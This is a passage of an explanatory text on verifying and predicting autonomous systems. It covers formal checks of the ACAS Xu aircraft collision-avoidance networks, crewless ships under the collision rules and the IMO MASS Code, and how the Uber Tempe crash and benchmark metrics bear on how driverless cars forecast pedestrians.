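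Their method, Reluplex, looks for a violation without going through all the combinations. It temporarily lets a node's output not match its input, then repairs the mismatch. In a small example, the algorithm checks whether the output of a network with two ReLU nodes can reach 0.5. The network returns its input unchanged for inputs between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts with every value at zero and raises the network's output to 0.5. This forces one node's output up to 0.5 while its input is still zero, so the algorithm raises the node's input too, and then the network's input. All the values are now consistent, so the output can reach 0.5. The algorithm considers a node's active and zero states separately only after the node has needed repair five times. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes in this way often settled the rest.

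One of the properties that they checked states that if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distance ρ in feet, angle θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds in feet per second:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ the score of "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

Reluplex searched for an input that meets the conditions in the first line but violates the conclusion. It found none for any of the 42 networks tested, after about eight hours of computing in total. The results for all ten properties were as follows.

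| Property | Networks tested | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
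| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
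| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Katz and colleagues tested 171 combinations of property and network. They proved that the property held in 130, refuted it in 36 and got no answer in five. The refutation of property 8 was useful because it produced a specific input at which the network disagreed with the original table. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

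### What the proofs leave out

The proofs cover the network's response to its inputs, but a sensor error could make those inputs misrepresent the aircraft's state. Katz and colleagues partly addressed this by testing robustness, meaning whether the preferred advisory stays the same when every input shifts by no more than a small amount δ. They tested five arbitrary points on one network. At three of them the advisory stayed the same for δ = 0.1, the largest value tested, but at the other two a shift of 0.05 was enough to change it. They could prove robustness across all inputs at once only for small networks. Reluplex also rounds numbers to save time, so its results are not mathematically guaranteed, although its checks keep rounding errors small.

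None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Each concerns one network's advice at one moment, but an encounter lasts many seconds, involves several networks and depends on whether someone carries out the advice. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with that of Jeannin and colleagues to show that following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart. This would still not show that anyone will follow the advice. Both TCAS computers at Überlingen worked as designed, so proving that they met their specification would not have prevented the accident.

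The hardest part may be choosing the properties. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than one second from passing or colliding. An alert then is far too late to be useful. The proof usefully rules out an absurd output, but it doesn't show that the network gives a warning in time. Property 2 has the opposite problem, as 35 of 36 networks violated it and the developers decided that this was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and can therefore rank "clear of conflict" last even for a slow intruder more than nine miles away. The proof could only reveal this behaviour, and accepting it was an engineering judgement that may well be right.

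*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the type commonly used to interpret camera images. It cites the ACAS Xu result as evidence that the approach could work for networks in real use. The property to be verified is harder to state for images. Engineers can define "an intruder directly ahead" with five numbers for ACAS Xu, but there is no comparable formula for all the images in which an aircraft is ahead.

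This matters for certification, the process by which aviation authorities approve equipment. Authorities normally expect a manufacturer to trace the software back to written requirements and to show by tests that it meets them. The individual weights in a network can't be traced to requirements in this way, so the evidence has to concern the network's overall behaviour. Katz and colleagues say the essential step in certifying ACAS Xu's networks is to prove that no input in a given set can cause an erroneous alert. Their results show that this is possible for small networks with a few precisely defined inputs. An authority would still need separate evidence about the sensors and the people who respond to the advisories, and would have to judge whether the list of properties is complete.

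## Sea: crewless ships under collision rules written for sailors

When two ships meet, the officers on watch predict each other's actions from rules both have learned, the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREGs). Ships have no system like TCAS to choose and coordinate their manoeuvres. The COLREGs bind every vessel on the high seas, with or without a crew, but their drafters wrote them with human crews in mind and left much to a sailor's judgement.

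### What each ship expects of the other

The US Coast Guard publishes the international rules and the rules for American inland waters in a single text. The rules distinguish three kinds of encounter between two powered vessels that can see each other.

| Encounter | How to recognise it | Who has to manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | The ships are on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side |
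| Crossing | The ships' paths cross at an angle | The ship that has the other on its starboard side keeps clear and avoids passing ahead of it |
| Overtaking | One ship comes up on the other from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam, the line straight out from its side | The overtaking ship keeps clear |

When two ships cross or one overtakes the other, the ship that must keep clear is the give-way vessel. The other, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed, because the give-way vessel can plan a safe path only if it can predict where the other ship will be. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once it is clear that the give-way vessel is not keeping clear, and it must do so when the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. In fog, where ships may detect each other only by radar, neither ship is the stand-on vessel and both must avoid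 a close encounter.

Under Rule 8, any change of course or speed to avoid a collision must, if circumstances allow, be "large enough to be readily apparent to another vessel observing visually or by radar", and sailors should avoid a series of small changes. This makes the manoeuvre legible, like the exaggerated reach of a robot's arm. A much smaller turn would often prevent the collision, but a larger one helps the people on the other ship see what the ship is doing.

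Under Rule 2 of the collision rules, a ship's owner, master and crew are responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by special circumstances, even if they obey the other rules. Rule 2 also permits a ship to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, reprints the rule in its guide for mariners.

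### One large turn and six small ones

Two ships, each making 15 knots, meet head-on from a distance of 6 nautical miles. They close at 30 knots, or half a mile a minute, so they have 12 minutes. Both should turn to starboard. Suppose, however, that one of them is crewless and turns at once, while the navigator of the other holds her course and watches the radar to see what it will do. If the crewless ship turns instantly by an angle θ when the distance is D, and both then hold their courses, their closest approach is

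D × sin(θ/2).

A turn of 30 degrees bends the track on the navigator's radar screen by only 15, because the radar shows motion relative to her own ship, which is moving at the same speed. The ships pass 6 × sin 15° = 1.55 miles apart.

Now suppose the crewless ship turns 5 degrees immediately and another 5 every two minutes, so that it has also turned 30 degrees after ten minutes. The table shows what the navigator's radar would display just before each new turn if its measurements were perfect. The forecast is the distance at which the ships would pass if neither changed course again.

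| Minutes elapsed | One turn of 30°: angle off her bow | One turn: forecast passing distance | Small turns: angle off her bow | Small turns: forecast passing distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8° | 1.55 miles | 0.5° | 0.26 miles |
| 4 | 6.9° | 1.55 miles | 1.9° | 0.48 miles |
| 6 | 13.2° | 1.55 miles | 4.9° | 0.65 miles |
| 8 | 23.8° | 1.55 miles | 11.8° | 0.78 miles |

The small turns end with the ships passing 0.91 miles apart, which is usually safe in open water. But for most of the encounter, the navigator has little reason to think that the other ship has seen her. A real radar also needs time to measure a new track. If it can measure a track's direction to within 3 degrees, it cannot reliably detect the first small turn, which changes the track by 2.5 degrees. The next turn begins before the measurement has settled.

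The uncertainty becomes dangerous if she acts on it. After four minutes of small turns, the ships' paths are only 0.13 miles (about 240 metres) apart sideways, less than the length of many cargo ships. Suppose she concludes that the other ship is not reacting and turns 15 degrees to port, perhaps because there is shallow water to starboard. The crewless ship makes its third small turn at the same moment, so both ships are heading 15 degrees towards the same side. While they hold those courses, the gap between their paths does not widen. The same problem arises when two aircraft try to avoid each other and both climb.

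A program that minimises its detour would not make the large turn by itself, because a single turn of 10 degrees at 6 miles is enough to pass half a mile clear and uses less time and fuel. Engineers have to add a separate requirement that others can understand the ship's manoeuvres.

### Why the rules are hard to program

Much of the difficulty comes from the rules' imprecise wording. A give-way vessel must act in "ample time", and ships must pass at a "safe distance". An officer interprets these terms according to the traffic, the weather and how well the ship handles. A program needs numbers or some other definite procedure, and the numbers would have to differ between the open ocean and a crowded strait.

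Different manufacturers may also choose incompatible timings. Suppose one company's ships give way six minutes before a predicted collision, while another's decide at eight minutes that a give-way vessel is not acting. When a ship from the first company must give way to one from the second, the stand-on vessel will always manoeuvre first, and the give-way vessel will begin its turn two minutes later, after the situation it planned for has changed. Each company could miss this problem even after testing its ships thoroughly against vessels that hold their course.

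Small measurement errors can reverse the two ships' roles. Suppose a fast ship approaches a slower one from behind and to the right. If it comes from 111 degrees off the slower ship's bow, the ships are crossing and the slower one has to give way. If it comes from 114 degrees, the fast ship is overtaking and has to keep clear. With errors of two degrees, both ships might keep their course and speed. Under the COLREGs, an officer who is in doubt must assume that her ship is overtaking. An overtaking ship also remains one even if its bearing later changes, so a program has to store how the encounter began.

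The COLREGs assign roles to pairs of ships. A ship with one vessel crossing from its right and another from its left must give way to the first and keep its course and speed for the second, but it can't do both. Ten ships in busy water form 45 pairs, and the COLREGs have no procedure for reconciling all their duties beyond the appeal to special circumstances and good seamanship.

Sailors also depart from the written rules by custom. Two officers may agree by radio to pass on the "wrong" side, or small craft in a harbour may keep out of the way of large ships regardless of who should give way. A crewless ship that follows the rules exactly can surprise people who expect these customs. If engineers instead train it on recordings of local traffic, it may learn habits that are wrong in the next port, which is a form of distribution shift.

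Researchers have often simplified the problem by programming only part of the COLREGs. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a controller that learns to follow a path and avoid collisions, using measures of collision risk. It covers only the rules most directly related to avoiding collisions. Sailors will expect a ship at sea to follow all of the rules, though a subset is a sensible start for research.

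### Scoring how nearly a ship breaks a rule

A simulated ship can avoid every collision and still break Rule 8, so testers need to check more than the distance between ships. Temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events, lets testers write a rule precisely enough for a computer to check. One version, signal temporal logic, also gives each simulated run a robustness score, which measures how far the run was from breaking the rule or, if it broke the rule, how badly.

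As an example, a tester might require that the ship always stay at least half a mile from the other and turn at least 20 degrees within a minute of starting its manoeuvre. If d is the distance in nautical miles and Δ the change of heading in degrees, the requirement is

always (d ≥ 0.5) and, at some time within 1 minute, (Δ ≥ 20).

For an "always" condition, the score is the smallest margin during the run. For an "at some time" condition, it is the largest margin in the period, since meeting the condition once is enough. For two conditions joined by "and", it is the lower of the two scores. To compare miles with degrees, the tester can divide each margin by its threshold. The large turn in the earlier example scores (1.55 − 0.5)/0.5 = 2.1 for distance and (30 − 20)/20 = 0.5 for visibility, so its overall score is 0.5. The small turns score 0.8 for distance but (5 − 20)/20 = −0.75 for visibility,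 so their overall score is −0.75. The negative score means the ship broke the rule.

In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben, Glomsrud and other researchers used such scores to choose which encounters to simulate, since nobody can simulate every combination of positions, courses and speeds. Their program fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of each encounter not yet simulated and how uncertain that estimate is. The program next simulates an encounter with a low or very uncertain score, then updates the model. If it estimates 0.6 ± 0.1 for one encounter and 0.3 ± 0.5 for another, it should try the second, where the true score may well be negative. It stops when it finds a violation or when the model predicts, with a chosen level of confidence, that every encounter in the range would score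 above zero. The researchers used it to test a collision avoidance system for a small, fast boat. It verified some requirements in a practical amount of time and also found violations that would have been difficult to find by hand.

The adaptive stress tests of ACAS X looked for the most probable failure, whereas this search looks for low scores regardless of how probable the encounter is. It can also indicate that a system scores well across a whole range of encounters. This is weaker than a proof, because the model assumes that similar encounters have similar scores. That assumption can fail at the boundary between crossing and overtaking, where a difference of one degree may change a ship's role and its entire manoeuvre. Testers would have to sample such boundaries much more densely.

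A score based on distance alone can also mislead. A ship half a mile from danger is safer if it can still turn away than if it has no room to turn. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022), which cites Torben and colleagues, addresses this problem for road vehicles by basing the score on predictions of how the vehicle can move next.

Engineers can use the violations for training as well as testing. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) trains a controller on encounters that make it break the rules. This should improve its compliance with the rules as the engineers formulated them, but the controller may learn to turn exactly 20 degrees because the penalty stops there. Its final test should therefore use different encounters and, ideally, different thresholds from those used in training.

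None of these scores shows whether a navigator on the other ship understands the manoeuvre. A direct test would put qualified navigators in a bridge simulator, show them encounters with crewless ships, and record how soon they recognise what each ship is doing and how they respond. The results would also supply better thresholds for the logic. If most navigators needed three minutes to notice a turn of 20 degrees, the requirement in the example would be too weak.

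### Two accidents with naval drone boats

In the summer of 2025, two accidents in US Navy tests involved much simpler predictions. Reuters investigated both in *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), published by the newspaper Dawn. In July, one boat stalled during a test off California meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. While officials were trying to fix the software, another boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the struck boat is adrift while the other approaches at high speed, hits a wave and rides up onto the first.

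A few weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat was towing an autonomous BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the events told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Two people familiar with the matter said that after the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied the boats' autonomy software. The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused either accident, and the company said it stood behind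 the product's safety.

This is much weaker evidence than the flight recorders provided for Überlingen. It doesn't show whether the moving boat detected the drifting one, or why it failed to avoid it. Under the COLREGs, a vessel that can't manoeuvre displays two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and others must keep clear. A boat whose software has stalled may be unable to signal, so the people and machines around it have to recognise the failure from its lack of movement.

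The captain of the support boat made an even simpler prediction, that a boat being towed will follow the rope. This held only as long as nothing could command the engine. When the link between two control programs fails, people nearby may not know which commands a boat will respond to. The safest remedy is a physical way to disable its propulsion before anyone tows it.

Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and could not do. The Navy may have little time to learn, because BlackSea was already producing dozens of boats a month. If these boats run the same software, a fault in it may affect all of them.

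### What the MASS Code asks of crewless ships

Commercial shipping now has an international standard for such vessels. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). It took effect on 1 July, but governments decide whether to apply it. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if people are on board. Morgan (2026) reports in *IMO Adopts MASS Code* that the IMO postponed a decision on passenger ships until it has more experience. The Code also excludes warships, so it would not have applied to the Navy's drone boats.

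The adopted text of the Code treats each function separately, so a ship might have autonomous collision avoidance but remotely operated mooring. It also allows the arrangement to change during a voyage, so a nearby navigator may meet the same ship under human control in the morning and software control in the afternoon. Morgan describes the Code as covering four degrees of autonomy, from computer advice for a crew to a ship that makes all its own decisions, but the adopted text does not define such degrees.

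**Operating limits.** The Code applies the idea of an operating domain at two levels. Each autonomous system has its own stated conditions, such as a maximum wave height, and should be able to detect when it is outside them. The ship as a whole has an "operational envelope", which includes the area, traffic, weather and communications in which it can operate safely. If fog blinds the cameras but the radar is good enough for the ship to continue, the camera system has left its domain, but the ship is still within its envelope, in a "degraded state". If the radar also fails, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and assessed in advance. If the fallback state also fails, contingency plans apply.

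**Human oversight.** A human master, who can be ashore, must be responsible for the ship at all times and have the means to intervene. The crew or remote operators must always be prepared to take over autonomous functions, with "ample time" and enough information to do so. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. Only one location may have control at a time, and both the ship and the control centre must show which one has it. This last provision addresses the kind of confusion that may have contributed to the towing accident.

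Developers should test components, then their integration, then the complete system. The Code recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale trials. The test plan should include faults, boundary conditions, and unexpected inputs and timing. A government can issue a provisional certificate that limits trials to a stated area and period. A software update weakens earlier evidence, and requiring a new survey after significant updates partly addresses this problem.

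Crewless ships must comply with the COLREGs and have no privileges over conventional ships. Their systems should assess the risk and act in good time, without creating an intolerable risk to other ships. For example, they should not avoid one vessel by turning dangerously towards another.

### What the Code leaves open

The Code repeats the COLREGs' requirements without translating them into terms a programmer or tester could measure. The overall standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and developers have to agree with their government on how to show that they meet it. This flexibility is reasonable while the technology is changing, but it allows two governments to approve ships built to incompatible interpretations of "ample time", as in the example of the crossing ships.

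In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Shani Friedman (2026), a lecturer in international law at the University of Haifa, works from a late draft of the Code and asks how a function can be autonomous if a human must oversee it. The adopted text largely avoids this contradiction, because it defines autonomous systems as ones that can determine their actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", and a person can supervise such a system without intervening. Supervision can still fail in practice, however. If an operator in charge of three ships needs five minutes to understand an encounter, a warning four minutes before a collision is useless, however good the override is. The Code sets no minimum time and no maximum number of ships per operator, although it suggests that the government may need to review its approval when a control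 centre takes on a second ship.

The Code covers the people on other ships less thoroughly. A ship should be able to notify its own crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but this provision does not mention nearby vessels, which may need the information most urgently. A ship that stops in a shipping lane because it has lost communications may be behaving as its designers intended and still surprise nearby crews. The Code also calls for remote operators to take part in realistic tests, but its list of matters for the test plan does not include whether other navigators can understand the ship's manoeuvres. A developer could add the simulator experiment described earlier to the plan at modest cost.

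Radio messages might help. At the same session, the IMO introduced a data exchange system that will let ships send more data, more securely, than the present tracking system, under rules expected to take effect in 2028 (IMO, 2026). If crewless ships used it to announce their intended turns, other ships would not have to infer them from radar. But as at Überlingen, an announced manoeuvre might not follow, and people on small craft without the equipment would still depend on what they could see.

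The IMO plans to settle some of these questions through an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. It aims to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records that several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target for adoption.

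The working group also ran out of time to discuss how the experience-building phase should operate. The committee left this to its next session, in December 2026, when a new working group is due to design the framework, a reporting form and a database. The form will determine what regulators can learn before the rules become binding. If it covers only accidents and equipment failures, they will miss encounters in which a crewless ship obeyed the rules but the officer on the other ship still had to guess what it was doing.

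## Land: the Tempe crash and how driverless cars forecast people

The officers of two ships know the same rules and usually have several minutes to apply them. A driverless car in a city has a few seconds, and many of the people around it don't follow the rules of the road. Pedestrians cross where they shouldn't and cyclists ride between lanes, so the car has to forecast where each of them will go. In 2018, a test car killed a woman after tracking her for more than five seconds without forecasting that she would cross its path.

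### The last six seconds in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in its final report (2019).

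The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, detected her soon afterwards. The software based its forecasts on an object's class, so it had to classify her as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object.

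| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast of her path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, since the history is gone | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
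| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

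Judging by the lane widths in the report, Herzberg walked a little over nine metres in those 5.6 seconds, averaging about 1.7 metres per second. If her pace was fairly steady, extending any one second of her track in a straight line would have shown her entering the car's lane. The software could not make that projection because it kept deleting the track.

Keeping her tracking history would not have been enough to predict that she would cross the road. When a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software forecast that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or cyclist would. Classifying her correctly would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It could have inferred from her speed and direction that she was crossing, but only if it had continuously classified her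 as a pedestrian, which it never did.

Uber knew that people cross in the middle of a block, but it had not built this knowledge into its cars' forecasts. Its training course prepared operators for such crossings, and the operators told the NTSB that they routinely saw them. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### Why nothing else stopped the car

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. So when avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 m/s², or a very sudden increase in braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less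 severe.

The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second wait began. Braking at 7 m/s² from then would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The NTSB rightly criticised the design, but the bad forecasts in the four seconds before the wait did more harm than the wait itself.

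Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and did not hit her. Uber ran this test itself on a crash it had already studied, so the result is little evidence of how the new software would handle other surprises.

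The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, a run-time safeguard that could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on, assuming perfect sensors. Braking began 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10 mph.

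That left the operator to prevent the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

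Uber's design thus relied on a forecast that its own operator would be watching when the software failed. The NTSB cites extensive research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the videos from inside the cars.

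### How cars forecast people now

Most current forecasting programs are neural networks trained on recordings of traffic. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, provides a widely used public collection of these recordings. According to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the collection contains more than 570 hours of driving, with ten measurements per second. A program receives one second of everyone's movements and must forecast the next eight seconds.

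According to *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting program usually receives a map and, for each road user, a type (such as vehicle or pedestrian) and a track of positions, speeds, headings and sizes. It outputs a small number of possible paths, usually six, each with a confidence score. For a woman at the kerb, the program might give 60% to waiting, 25% to crossing and 15% to walking along the pavement. The car's planner then looks for a route that is acceptable given all three possibilities.

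Training is difficult because each recording shows only one of the futures that could have happened. If a pedestrian waited, the recording contains no evidence that she might have crossed. The common "winner-take-all" method mainly corrects the predicted path closest to what happened. The program then often produces several nearly identical paths, with no clear reason to trust one more than another.

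Zhou, Hu and colleagues make the program generate its paths in order, taking account of those it has already produced. During training, the first path close enough to the recorded one counts as correct, and any later path that repeats it counts as wrong. This encourages later paths to cover other possibilities, such as a person crossing when the first path showed them waiting. It also trains the program to put the most likely path first.

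### Measuring the errors

If y(t) is where a person was at time step t, ŷ(t) is where the program forecast that she would be, and the forecast has T steps, the two basic measures are

average displacement error = (1/T) × Σ |ŷ(t) − y(t)|,

final displacement error = |ŷ(T) − y(T)|.

If a forecast is wrong by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 metres at three successive steps, the average displacement error is 0.6 metres and the final displacement error is 1.1 metres. When a program predicts six paths, benchmarks normally score only the best one and put "min" before the name of the measure. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the paths ends within a set distance of the true position. *HiMAP* (2026), which describes another forecasting program, uses the common limit of two metres.

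Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge asked programs to forecast several road users together. Zhou, Hu and colleagues, whose program won, list these results:

| Program | Average error, best of six | Final error, best of six | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's simple baseline | 1.91 m | 5.03 m | 77.5% |
| IMPACT | 0.97 m | 2.27 m | 43.2% |
| TrajFlow | 0.94 m | 2.15 m | 41.8% |
| Parallel ModeSeq (the winner) | 0.77 m | 1.69 m | 37.8% |

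The winner's average error is less than half the width of a car, but in more than a third of cases, none of its six forecasts was close enough to what happened. Forecasting one road user at a time is easier. On Waymo's 2024 benchmark for that task, a related program by the same researchers had an average error of 0.53 metres and a miss rate of 12.4%. The interaction challenge also uses harder scenes, so forecasting several people together explains only part of the difference.

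These measures ignore the confidence scores. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a version that adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the confidence in the best path. The penalty is related to the Brier score. On Argoverse 2, another public benchmark, Zhou, Hu and colleagues report a final error of 1.26 metres without the penalty and 1.87 with it, so the average penalty is 0.61. Giving each of the six paths an equal confidence of one sixth would produce a penalty of 0.69. The program often includes a path close to the true one, but it is only slightly better than an even split at identifying which path that is.

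### How a low average hides the path that matters

Suppose that 1,000 pedestrians are walking beside a road and ten of them step into it. Program A forecasts the 990 who stay on the pavement to within 0.2 metres, but expects the other ten to stay there too and is wrong about them by 6 metres. Program B is wrong by 0.3 metres for everyone, including those who step out. The average errors are

A: (990 × 0.2 + 10 × 6) / 1,000 = 0.26 metres,

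B: 0.30 metres.

Program A would rank higher on a benchmark that used this measure, even though its forecasts miss every person the car might hit. The miss rate does show the difference, but 1% against 0% is easy to overlook beside other results.

Another problem with scoring the best of six paths is that it ignores the program's confidence in each. If a program forecasts five paths along the pavement and gives one into the road a confidence of 2%, it gets full credit when the person steps out. A planner that ignores paths below 5% would still hit her. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which deals with rare movements, also scores the single most likely path. That score is more relevant to a planner that acts on one forecast.

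Forecasting benchmarks usually supply the tracks and types of the road users. A program tested on the Tempe crash in this way would have received an unbroken track labelled "pedestrian", and would probably have done well. Uber's software failed because it couldn't produce such a track. Some researchers test detection and forecasting together, but this can also leave people out. *MC-DeTra* (2026) scores forecasts only for vehicles that its program has detected, at a setting where it detects 80% of them. The forecasting score therefore excludes the other 20%, as well as all pedestrians. The paper warns that the choice of setting changes which road users are counted.

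### The freezing robot

Even a good forecast can leave a machine unable to move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this problem, now known as the freezing robot problem, in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). It arises when a planner forecasts people as if they would not react to the robot.

Suppose three people are walking side by side down a corridor, with gaps of 0.8 metres between them, and a delivery robot 0.6 metres wide comes the other way. The robot can just fit through a gap. But if its forecast of each person's position could be wrong by 0.2 metres in either direction, it can count on a gap of only 0.4 metres. If there is also no space beside the walls, it treats every route as blocked and stops. Its forecasts become less certain the further ahead it looks, so in a dense crowd it may find no route.

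More accurate forecasts do not solve this. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone else's path exactly, if its planner doesn't model cooperation. If the gaps between people in the corridor are only 0.5 metres wide, the robot cannot fit through. People would see it coming and each move aside a little, but the planner can't find this solution because it treats their paths as fixed.

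One remedy is to avoid places where the robot might freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) forecasts where pedestrians will leave a robot no room and steers the robot around that area. The researchers report that this reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. A car has fewer options because it has to stay on the road. When joining a line of traffic with 15-metre gaps, it may wait until rush hour is over if it assumes that nobody will slow down for it.

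### Forecasting people together, and the car's effect on them

In joint prediction, a program forecasts combinations of movements by several road users. Suppose two cars meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one, and each is equally likely to go first or wait. A program that forecasts them separately gives each car a 50% chance of going. Multiplying these chances gives a 25% chance that both go and collide, and a 25% chance that both wait. But one driver almost always waits for the other, so a joint forecast would give each car a nearly 50% chance of going while the other waits.

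Forecasting all road users together also gives a planner fewer combinations to consider. If a program forecasts six paths separately for each of eight road users, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations, most of which make no sense. A program like the one by Zhou, Hu and colleagues instead produces six versions of the whole scene, each with a confidence score.

A joint forecast still doesn't tell the car how others would respond if it did something different. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues addressed this in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They assumed that a human driver chooses the action h that is best for her given the car's action u, according to a reward function learned from examples of human driving. The car then looks for the action with the best result after her response:

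choose u to maximise R_car(u, h*(u)), where h*(u) is the h that maximises R_human(u, h).

A car with this kind of planner can solve the problem of the 15-metre gaps. It predicts that if it starts to move over, the driver behind will probably slow down rather than hit it. It therefore begins the manoeuvre, and the gap widens.

This makes the car less timid, but a wrong forecast can do more harm. If the car expects a driver to yield and she doesn't, because she is looking at her phone or refuses to give way, the two may crash. Wrongly expecting nobody to yield only loses the car some time. Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, add that people are not the rational decision-makers that such methods often assume, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of road users.

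### Cars that make themselves easier to predict

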